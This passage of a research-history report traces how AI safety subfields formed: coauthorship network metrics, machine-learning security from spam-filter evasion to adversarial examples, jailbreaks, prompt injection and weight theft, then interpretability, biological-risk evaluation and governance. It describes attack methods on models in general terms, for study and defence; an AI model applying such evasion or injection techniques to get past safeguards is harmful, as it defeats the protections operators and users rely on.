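Longer author lists can raise α even if no two groups ever collaborate. A field with 30 two-author papers and no author in common has 60 authors and 30 links. If 30 six-author papers then appear, all by new people and again with no author in common, the field has 240 authors and 480 links. Authors have increased fourfold and links sixteenfold, so α is 2, far higher than in any field in the table. Yet the largest component has only six people, or 2.5% of the field.

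Real networks can also densify without forming a giant component. Lietz divided a century of research on social networks into five subfields and found densification exponents between 1.18 and 1.31. Three of the five still had no giant component in 2012. For the whole field, the exponent was 1.24 over the century but 1.13 after 1998.

A few very long author lists can also make a field look more connected than it is, because they can produce a giant component by themselves. In a field of 171 people, one paper with 100 authors would put 58% of them in the same component. This is a problem for AI safety, where agendas such as the Singapore Consensus have more than 100 contributors. Signing a joint statement is much weaker evidence of collaboration than running an experiment together. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding papers with more than 20 authors.

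Old disciplines can also develop a giant component when their researchers start to collaborate more widely. *Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network* (2012) found that the largest component in mathematics grew from 37% of authors in 1985–89 to 65% in 2005–09. In transport research, according to *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), the largest component grew from 3.4% in 1975 to 67.4% in 2025, partly because machine-learning projects brought several institutions together.

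Densification also occurs in established fields. *Graph Evolution* reports exponents of 1.08 to 1.15 for five large categories of physics preprints, such as astrophysics, although its networks link authors to papers and are not directly comparable. Bettencourt and Kaiser concluded in 2008 that a giant component is probably necessary for a scientific breakthrough but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since an established field can consist of groups that seldom need each other.

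A giant component therefore shows that many people are connected through joint papers. They may well share concepts, because it is hard to write a paper together otherwise, but people also collaborate to get data, equipment or a famous coauthor. The network also does not show whether their results are correct.

### Measuring the exponent for AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a value of α for AI safety or any of its subfields. The closest measurement is in *Mapping Literature Landscapes with Data-Driven Discovery* (2024), which reports an α of 1.06 for MOEA/D, a family of algorithms that look for good compromises between competing goals. That value is near the bottom of the range for the nine fields. Roytburg and Miller had suitable data on AI safety but used it to measure the division between safety and ethics. A 200-paper corpus of AI safety research contains a giant component,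 but the corpus is a single snapshot, so it cannot show how the links grew.

To measure α, an analyst would count all the authors (N) and linked pairs (E) up to each year, plot the logarithm of E against the logarithm of N, and take the slope. The size of the largest component and the average distance within it would show which stage the network had reached. The analyst should do this for AI safety as a whole and for each subfield, because alignment and machine-learning security could each have a dense core with little connection between them.

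The 1,780 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled would be a good starting corpus because they include work from labs such as Anthropic and Redwood Research. But picking papers by employer brings in colleagues who already write together, which could inflate the number of links. A second corpus chosen only by subject would show how large this effect is.

The analyst should also keep authors with a single paper, whom Roytburg and Miller dropped for their own purposes. People who joined the field last year have had little time to write a second paper, so excluding them would remove recent arrivals far more often than early ones and distort the growth curve. The analyst should then repeat the calculation without papers that have more than 20 authors, and again with links that expire after five years.

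Choosing a baseline is the hardest part. The 50-topic study compared its topics with randomly selected physics papers, but random papers from a large collection seldom share authors, so almost any real topic would look cohesive beside them. A fairer comparison would use other machine-learning topics of similar size and age. If AI safety had the same α and the same growth in its largest component as those topics, its network would reflect how machine-learning researchers normally collaborate. A clearly higher α, with similar author lists, would be good evidence that separate groups were joining faster than usual.

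Dates could help show whether shared ideas came before collaboration. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) describes work by Guo and colleagues, who found that new topics tend to begin with a burst of keywords, followed by rapid growth in the number of authors and by citations to a wider range of disciplines. If new safety terms spread across several groups before those groups wrote papers together, shared ideas would be a plausible cause of the collaboration. If the joint papers came first, funding, shared employers or personal contacts would be more plausible causes.

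## How machine-learning security formed and entered AI safety

Machine-learning security began in the early 2000s, when email providers used machine learning to filter spam and spammers rewrote their messages to get through. Neither parent field could solve this problem alone, because it required both security researchers' knowledge of how deliberate attackers behave and machine-learning researchers' knowledge of how the filters worked.

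### Spam filters and the first workshops

Researchers had already applied machine learning to security in intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security, begins its timeline with a 1987 paper by Denning that framed intrusion detection as a learning problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a design challenge for intrusion detectors in 1998, and KDD, a data-mining conference, held another in 1999. Contestants' detectors had to recognise break-ins but did not have to withstand an attacker who studied them and adapted.

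Dalvi and colleagues studied that kind of attacker in a 2004 KDD paper that treated spam filtering as a game (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). The filter's designer first trains it on ordinary mail. The spammer then works out the best way to evade that filter, and the designer retrains it to resist. The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and options, which is a weakness because real spammers hide theirs.

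Evasion could take little effort. When Rios Insua and colleagues added one harmless word to each spam message, a standard filter's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%.

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the subfield, dates its beginning to the Dalvi paper and to work by Lowd and Meek soon afterwards. Security researchers joined in 2006, when Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked at a computer-security symposium whether machine learning could be secure. They distinguished attacks on a model's training data from attacks on the finished model, and researchers still use that distinction.

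Conferences in both parent fields then began hosting workshops on the topic. NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, hosted one in 2007. CCS, a leading security conference, started an annual workshop called AISec in 2008. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on learning, security and privacy in 2014. Neither history records who met whom at these events, so the workshops may have created collaborations or just given existing collaborators somewhere to meet.

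### Two routes to the same discovery

In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to fool it. Their most aggressive attempt worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected the detector was robust because its model was nonlinear, meaning it did more than add up a score for each feature of a file.

Biggio and Roli, who worked on pattern recognition and its uses in security, thought the attack had been too weak. With colleagues, they designed a stronger one based on the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the input. It fooled nonlinear models, including neural networks. Two of their coauthors, Šrndić and Laskov, later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Another coauthor, Nelson, had worked on the 2006 security paper. By publishing at a European machine-learning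 conference, the team brought its work on a security problem to machine-learning researchers.

Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar result while studying deep learning, with no attacker in mind. They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the object or its background to look different. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples and presented the work at ICLR in 2014.

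The deep-learning result attracted far more attention, and the two groups that had found the same phenomenon were still not reading each other's work. Biggio and Roli counted over 150 preprints on the subject in two years, and complained that many newcomers dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered existing methods. They have a personal interest, because their own 2013 paper is among the neglected work, but the record of earlier papers and workshops supports their complaint.

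The two groups also wanted to measure different things. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that causes an error, which is a good way to study a network's sensitivity. A security engineer needs to know how much damage an attacker could do with a given amount of freedom. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a model's accuracy against attacks of increasing strength, because the model that does best on ordinary inputs may do worst under a strong attack.

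### Broken defences and shared tests

Researchers soon proposed many defences for deep networks, and others broke them. One early defence, distillation, failed when attackers developed their attack on a substitute model and then used it against the original. As with Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector, the mistake was to assume that a system that survived an attack designed for something else would also survive an attack designed for it.

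These failures gave machine-learning researchers a reason to work with people who were good at attacking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, has nine authors, including Carlini, who had published attacks at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, and Madry, who had published a defence at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The guide covers both traditions' reasons for studying defences, which are to protect against real attackers and to understand why machines make mistakes that people do not.

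Shared code also helped. Papernot and colleagues released CleverHans, a library of attacks and defences built on the machine-learning software TensorFlow. It let security and machine-learning groups run the same tests and compare results. Rios Insua and colleagues consider CleverHans of major importance to the subfield.

Better tests did not produce a lasting solution. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even the simplest version of the problem, defending against small changes to images, remains largely unsolved, and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

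### A conference of its own

In February 2023, the engineering society IEEE held the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in Raleigh, North Carolina. In the call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) described the aim as a "unified, coherent scientific community".

Papernot chaired the programme committee with McDaniel, a security researcher who had supervised his doctorate. According to *Keynote Announcement* (2023), a short biography, a Google fellowship funded that doctorate, and Papernot then spent a year at Google Brain, the company's AI research group. He later helped organise both IEEE S&P and NeurIPS.

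dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* lists the next two meetings, in Toronto and Copenhagen. The fourth took place in Munich in March 2026. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), from a German AI institute, names Rieck, who leads a group on machine learning and security, as one of its two programme chairs.

The 2024 meeting published 34 papers on topics including privacy and fairness as well as attacks. In *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, Wyllie (2024) reports that Papernot was pleased the community, which had come together at workshops and both fields' conferences, now had "its own home". AI safety as a whole still had no equivalent conference in 2025.

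Much of the subfield still publishes outside SaTML. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use spreadsheet-like data, found 53 publications in 46 venues. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences, selected 54 works, of which 28 came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, seven from the four main security conferences, and none from SaTML. SaTML now gives researchers a place to meet, but it has not replaced the older venues, which probably still count for more in university hiring.

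### Attacks on language models

Chatbots gave security researchers a target that alignment researchers had helped build. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, partly with methods from alignment research. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce content that this training is meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while it does a task for someone else.

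Rando and colleagues work at the AI company Anthropic and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier published attacks on machine-learning models at security conferences. The four argue that the move to language models has made the subfield's problems harder to define, solve and measure.

Researchers could agree on the rules for testing attacks on image classifiers. A typical test let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, about 3%, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because the attacker can write anything. Harmful content also has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. That judge makes mistakes, and a defence that filters text in much the same way as the judge can score very well without being effective.

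The most useful skills have changed too. Automated searches used to find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people could. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still do better than automated searches at attacking language models, often with techniques that resemble persuasion more than mathematics. Outsiders also struggle to repeat experiments on commercial models, because companies update the models without saying what has changed.

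The full title of Rando and colleagues' paper says that research on attacking and defending language models "Is Not Making Any Progress", but the text is more moderate. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks. They also consider the reply that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which would make slow progress unsurprising. Their evidence about measurement is convincing, but it weakens the title's claim, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, it is also hard to show that there has been none.

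### How the subfield joined AI safety

Machine-learning security first connected to AI safety through robustness. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) divided work on robust AI into four parts: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification has no unwanted consequences, preventing manipulation by outsiders (security), and keeping the system under human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was narrower. It covered robustness but concentrated on accidents, and mentioned security as valuable work outside its scope.

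The two agendas could differ on security and still both include robustness, because handling unfamiliar inputs is a similar technical problem whether they arise by chance or someone designs them to fool the model. This overlap helps explain why adversarial examples feature so heavily in CSET's count of safety research.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Lin, Sun and Shroff, uses an analogy to distinguish safety from security. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. As a safety measure, she can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to detect accidental errors. This fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a security measure, such as a code that depends on a secret key. The US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences supported the researchers.

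Security failures and safety failures can cause each other. Someone who hacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and an attacker can exploit a model's existing biases to spread disinformation. Safety and security also conflict sometimes, because publishing how a model works helps people find accidental faults but also helps attackers.

Intent does not always separate safety from security, since someone may wear sunglasses to defeat a facial-recognition camera or because the sun is out. The distinction between the two fields is more useful for deciding what counts as a failure. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) applies it to a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. People who work on safety look at the consequences, so they may not worry about a jailbreak that reveals only what is already in a library. Those who work on security would count the same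 jailbreak as a failure because it got past a protection, whatever the user learned from it.

Red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses, brought people from machine-learning security and AI safety into the same companies. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of red-teaming language models to reduce harmful output. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* cites the study among security methods and recommends that red teams look for both accidental failures and openings for attackers, so a red team can use people from either background.

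The theft of model weights was the next connection between security and AI safety, because safety researchers who worried about misuse also had to worry about theft. A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, and Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify a model is strictly more powerful than one who can only choose its inputs.

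AI infrastructure security, a different specialism from machine-learning security, is mainly responsible for protecting model weights. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between the two fields with two ways to copy a model.

| | Machine-learning security | AI infrastructure security |
|---|---|---|
| How someone copies the model | Queries it many times and trains an imitation on the answers | Gains access to the file and copies it |
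| What the attacker exploits | The model's own behaviour | Weaknesses in computers, suppliers or staff |
| Typical protection | Limits on queries, monitoring of use | Access controls, encryption, secure hardware |

Bieringer and colleagues note that practitioners tend to treat both cases as a leaked model because the damage is the same. But the two cases need different defences, since limiting queries does not stop a thief who has the file, and securing the data centre does not stop a paying customer from querying the model too often.

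Safety agendas now treat infrastructure security as a separate area. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI reliability and security, made hardware and infrastructure security one of its top-level categories. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks individual projects, and places a risk-management framework for AI agents tenth for importance but fourth for cost-effectiveness.

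The same agenda connects infrastructure security to control research by treating the model itself as a potential intruder. It proposes using formal verification, which checks by mathematical proof that software has a required property, to limit what AI agents can do inside the company that runs them. A company has advantages in securing its own systems that it lacks when protecting outside customers, such as control over more of the hardware and software.

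### More attacks than defences

Security researchers and machine-learning researchers still publish different kinds of work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) measured the difference using the reference lists of 16 review papers. Zhang labelled each cited work as attack or defence by its main contribution, and excluded surveys, benchmarks and unclear cases. Removing duplicates left 1,162 papers, with 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

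| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

Three conferences differed greatly from the average for AI venues. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and by even more at two others. Across preprints and all remaining venues, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

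Zhang proposes several causes. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, whereas people expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who adapt, without making the model much less useful. A successful attack also makes a clearer story for reviewers. Cost matters too, because a university laboratory can demonstrate a weakness that only a manufacturer could fix, for example by redesigning a chip. Companies may also keep their defences secret, in which case the published record understates how much defensive work they do.

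Some imbalance may be appropriate in a young field, since nobody can design a good defence against an unknown threat. Zhang replies that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, but it opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. This is a fair reply for image classifiers, which researchers had been attacking for years by then. It is less convincing for language models and the agents built on them, where the threats are newer. Zhang also considers the view that good defences already exist but too few people are available to put them into use, a problem that more papers would not fix.

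The sample is the study's main weakness. Many of the 16 reviews are about a particular type of attack, so their reference lists contain more attack papers. In Zhang's table, the reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers before duplicates were removed, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of attacks, which cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers, reduces the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of defences with mathematical guarantees instead, which cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.92. Either change is larger than the gap between Zhang's headline figure and an even split.

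Zhang's second sample has a similar problem. Its fifteen surveys average 2.15 attack papers per defence paper, but averaging the ratios gives a short, lopsided survey as much weight as a long one. The table also contains a sixteenth survey, with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, for which Zhang gives no ratio. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys gives 1.45 attack papers per defence paper.

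Some labels are also debatable. Zhang classifies tools that defeat facial recognition as attacks, but people who use them to avoid surveillance would probably call them defences.

The difference between venues is more informative than the overall ratio, but it depends on the same reviews. The review of guaranteed defences probably cites mostly AI conferences, which would make those conferences look more interested in defence. *Landseer* provides some independent evidence of the difference, since it drew four times as many defences from three machine-learning conferences as from four security conferences. But those machine-learning conferences are also much bigger. Security venues appear to favour attacks, but this evidence doesn't establish how much defence research the field ought to have.

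### Where the parent fields still work differently

In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford University programme brought together security staff and red-teamers from companies, academics who attack machine-learning models, lawyers and government officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) describes what they agreed on.

They started from the premise that a flaw in an AI model is very different from an ordinary software bug. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but a flaw in a model comes from the interaction of its training data and its learning algorithm, so fixing it may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or be impossible. If a company updates its model continually, a flaw or its fix may also disappear with the next version.

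The workshop participants wanted security practitioners to collaborate more closely with researchers who attack machine-learning models. By some counts, research on such attacks was less than 1% of academic AI research, and much of it assumed that attackers had unrealistic powers, such as the ability to alter individual pixels in the image a system receives. Security practitioners could help identify more likely threats. They would also need training, because participants warned companies against giving AI flaws to existing security teams without extra skills and resources.

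*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) supports that warning. Six researchers examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, all from the four main security conferences. Every paper had at least three methodological pitfalls, and problems with data collection were especially common. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it themselves, but expert reviewers had accepted all 30 papers.

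The two traditions also differ on how to report flaws. In ordinary computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, and the vendor has an agreed period to fix it before the details become public. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each known flaw a number. Most people at the 2022 workshop thought such procedures could be extended to AI and saw no need for a separate system.

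Bieringer and colleagues say that simply applying the existing procedures to AI is "doomed to fail". The agreed waiting period makes little sense if the vendor cannot fix the flaw. A catalogue of flaws is less useful when almost every model has the same ones, so they propose recording which flaws attackers actually exploit. AI flaws are also harder to demonstrate to others because the evidence may include a confidential model or private data. Of the nine AI incident databases they found, only one focused on AI security.

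Their alternative still borrows much from existing practice. They suggest an independent body to oversee reports, and want companies to share harmful inputs in batches so that vendors can prepare for the next round of training. They would also reuse standard documents that already describe models. Their disagreement with the workshop is therefore smaller than "doomed to fail" implies, since both groups think current procedures need changes. The strongest reason for more than modest changes is that many AI flaws have no reliable fix.

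Little of this has reached practice, judging by companies' policies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outside researchers. Of these vendors, 36% had no disclosure channel, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The earliest mention dated from 2018, about 14 years after the first studies of attacks on spam filters.

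Where policies did cover AI, vendors were more willing to accept reports of problems that resembled traditional security flaws. Model copying was in scope in 90% of cases, prompt injection in 71%, harmful output in 45% and jailbreaks in 27%. Researchers who find a way to make a model produce dangerous content therefore often have nowhere to report it. Yet when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI vendors, they found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content.

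## How interpretability, biological-risk evaluation and AI governance formed

Machine-learning security took nearly 19 years to go from the first studies of attacks on spam filters to having its own conference. Interpretability, biological-risk evaluation and AI governance are younger and draw on different disciplines, so their histories can help show whether such slow development is typical.

### Interpretability started twice

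Developers choose a neural network's design and training data, but they don't write the rules it follows. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two groups that tried to work out those rules for language models but had little contact with each other for several years.

The older group of interpretability researchers came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. By 2016 they were studying how neural networks represent grammar. They held their first workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. ACL, a leading NLP conference, added an interpretability track in 2020.

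The other group began with image recognition. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Olah wanted to know what individual neurons compute and how they work together. For example, his group found a car detector that responded to wheels in the lower part of the object. OpenAI researchers published this work as a series of online articles between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah and others then left to found Anthropic, where they turned to language models, which the NLP group was already studying.

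Until mid-2023, the mechanistic group mostly shared its work on blogs, forums and chat servers that many NLP researchers didn't read. When it began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was reinventing their methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the group replied that detailed mechanistic explanations gave a deeper understanding of the models.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give a good example of how the label "mechanistic" depended partly on who had done the work, though they are not neutral, since their own earlier papers belong to the NLP tradition. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the answer. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the method to a 2022 paper, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also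 classed the method as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as not mechanistic. In machine-learning security, deep-learning researchers similarly overlooked a decade of earlier work on attacks.

At first, neuroscience contributed ideas more than collaborators. Mechanistic interpretability researchers looked for neurons that respond to a single concept, as some neuroscientists had done in the brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah said he knew little about neuroscience and listed reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, including that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like.

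Researchers found that most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a method from signal processing, helped separate these concepts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei reports that the method found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei runs Anthropic and wrote the essay partly to attract researchers, including neuroscientists, so it emphasises the successes.

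In a hiring post, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that most of its members had previously worked in other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience. Much of this mixing of fields would not appear in a coauthorship network, because a physicist who joins an AI company and writes papers with its staff would look like any other machine-learning researcher.

Mechanistic interpretability became a possible career for a few people in 2021, when Anthropic made it a central part of its research. That year, MATS, a fellowship that trains new AI safety researchers, began to bring in people from outside machine learning. By April 2024 Anthropic was advertising several interpretability jobs, although its *Circuits Updates* (2024) still called the field small.

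The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine-learning conference took place at ICML later that year. The next one, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. By then many NLP researchers had also adopted the "mechanistic" label, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to students, free pizza and grants.

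### Biological-risk evaluation needed a laboratory

To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, AI researchers can give it a biology exam, but they need biologists to judge whether its advice would work and whether a beginner could follow it.

Early public studies tested planning and information search. Soice and colleagues at MIT published one in 2023, and teams at OpenAI and the research organisation RAND followed in 2024. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure more practical knowledge. It has 322 questions about problems that come up in virus research, with photographs and microscope images. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, supported the work through its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

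Computer-based tests and laboratory tests have given very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Beginners with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that included an expert comparison.

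*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real equipment. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models as well as the internet.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), but people with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

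With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it used models that are now well over a year old. It is stronger evidence that a good score on a computer test doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. AI companies therefore need people who can run laboratory trials as well as people who can write test questions.

Such trials are hard for outsiders to run. Hong and colleagues had a fully equipped laboratory and used models without their usual safety filters, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. Access to results and materials can also be limited. SecureBio, for instance, shares its test questions with safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, found few earlier public attempts to measure this kind of help in a working laboratory. Public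 papers probably cover less of the work in this subfield than in interpretability.

Specialised training is recent. In late 2025, ERA invited applications for a new eight-week programme in Cambridge, England, in *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*. Pivotal, another fellowship organiser, ran its first nine-week biodefence programme in London from August 2026 and accepted people with no experience of biology. Some established jobs already existed, such as that of SecureBio's director of AI, who is listed as a mentor in MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe*. The listing's criteria for work on evaluations include both engineering skills with language models and knowledge of biosecurity.

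### AI governance grew out of the study of war and peace

AI governance started with the question of how rival laboratories and governments should handle powerful AI, which better engineering could not answer. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) imagines a leading AI laboratory that expects that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory, its rivals and several governments would then have to decide what to do, and each would have reasons to fear the others.

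The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI, a research centre, at Oxford in 2018. He had previously studied the causes of war, including the role of reputation and honour. According to the centre's own history, it grew out of a group at Yale in 2016 and another at Oxford in 2017. Other groups may have been working on similar questions.

AI governance took theories and historical precedents from its parent disciplines, whereas interpretability took techniques. Among the early governance documents, Dafoe's agenda covers inequality, public opinion, international trade and finance, and international security. Zwetsloot's (2018) list of research topics includes the history of arms control, theories of arms races, economists' models of innovation races, and earlier technologies such as nuclear power. GovAI's *About us* adds law. The subfield also had early links to technical research, and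 Dafoe thanks both Olah and Amodei in the agenda's acknowledgements.

Most political scientists did not follow others into AI governance. In 2018, Dafoe called scholarly attention to the AI revolution negligible. In 2023, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues found in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that political scientists had still paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging global rules for it.

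AI governance grew through research centres and fellowships. GovAI was running a fellowship by 2019 and became independent of Oxford in 2021. Its former members have gone to governments, think tanks and AI companies, so people could make a career in AI governance without a university post. Dafoe thought newcomers might get up to speed in several months, compared with years in a mature field.

### How far apart are the parent disciplines?

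Interpretability borrowed from nearby fields such as signal processing, while biological-risk evaluation combined machine learning with virology, which is much further away. Rao–Stirling diversity is a measure that takes this distance into account:

Δ = Σ d_ij·p_i·p_j

Here p_i is the share of a paper's references in discipline i, and d_ij is the distance between disciplines i and j, from 0 for identical disciplines to 1 for completely unrelated ones. Analysts often estimate this distance from citation patterns. The sum below counts each pair in both orders, so it is twice what it would be if each pair were counted once.

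Consider two invented papers with 20 references each.

| Number of references | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Machine learning | Machine learning |
| 6 | Statistics | Virology |
| 4 | Computer vision | Law |

For paper A, suppose that machine learning is 0.2 from statistics and 0.1 from computer vision, and that statistics and computer vision are 0.3 apart. For paper B, suppose that machine learning is 0.8 from virology and 0.9 from law, and that virology and law are 0.9 apart. Then

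Δ(A) = 2 × (0.5·0.3·0.2 + 0.5·0.2·0.1 + 0.3·0.2·0.3) ≈ 0.12

Δ(B) = 2 × (0.5·0.3·0.8 + 0.5·0.2·0.9 + 0.3·0.2·0.9) ≈ 0.53

Paper B scores more than four times as high, although both papers cite three disciplines in the same proportions. The score also depends on how evenly the references are spread, so an occasional citation of a distant discipline adds little to it. If paper B had 18 references to machine learning and one each to virology and law, its score would drop to 0.16.

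*How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) compared British research groups by the subjects they published in. Three groups that study innovation scored between 0.73 and 0.81, and three business schools scored between 0.60 and 0.72. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the analysts used the same list of disciplines and the same distances between them.

Nobody appears to have published a Rao–Stirling score for an AI safety subfield. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) used the measure to assess the variety of topics within AI research, not the disciplines it draws on. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, which compares 106,622 papers from 13 conferences in five broad areas: general AI, machine learning, computer vision, NLP, and web search and information retrieval.

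Li and colleagues used Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of disciplines and the balance between them:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The mix of disciplines was measured separately for the literature that flows into each area and the literature that flows out. Machine learning drew on the widest mix, averaging about 1.9, compared with about 1.5 for the other areas. For the literature flowing out, computer vision and machine learning averaged about 2.0, and web research about 1.4. Most of these averages changed little between 2000 and 2024.

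Entropy ignores the distance between disciplines, so both invented papers score 1.03. The discipline labels also look unreliable, because they list computational mechanics, normally the computer simulation of physical structures, as a major source for both computer vision and web research. The study is reasonable evidence that machine learning draws on a wider mix of subjects than neighbouring fields, but it doesn't measure any safety subfield.

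A Rao–Stirling study of AI safety would have to classify references that databases often leave out. *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013), for example, could classify a reference by discipline only if Web of Science indexed the journal. Many references in mechanistic interpretability are to preprints and blog posts. An analyst would need to label those by hand or with a language model, and check a sample of the labels.

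### What researchers gain and lose by crossing disciplines

Papers that combine distant ideas can attract many citations, especially when the rest of the paper is conventional. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, and compared how often each pairing occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. Papers with mostly very conventional pairings and a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than lone authors to add unusual combinations to familiar work.

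Shi and Evans (2023) studied tens of millions of papers and patents in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts*. They built a model to predict which keywords and cited journals would occur together, then looked for combinations the model rated unlikely. Work with these combinations was more likely to be among the most cited 10%. It arose most often when researchers from one field published a solution for readers in a distant field, and less often from teams that mixed several disciplines.

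Interpretability fits both patterns to some extent. Its papers are mostly conventional machine learning with an occasional borrowed technique, and many of its researchers came from other fields. But these studies cover only published work, and many unusual combinations probably failed before publication.

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres and the roughly 32,000 articles they had published. The scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary received more citations but published fewer papers. Leahey and colleagues suggest that these scientists had more to learn, found it harder to collaborate or had more trouble with reviewers. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) found that more interdisciplinary proposals to the Australian Research Council were less likely to be funded.

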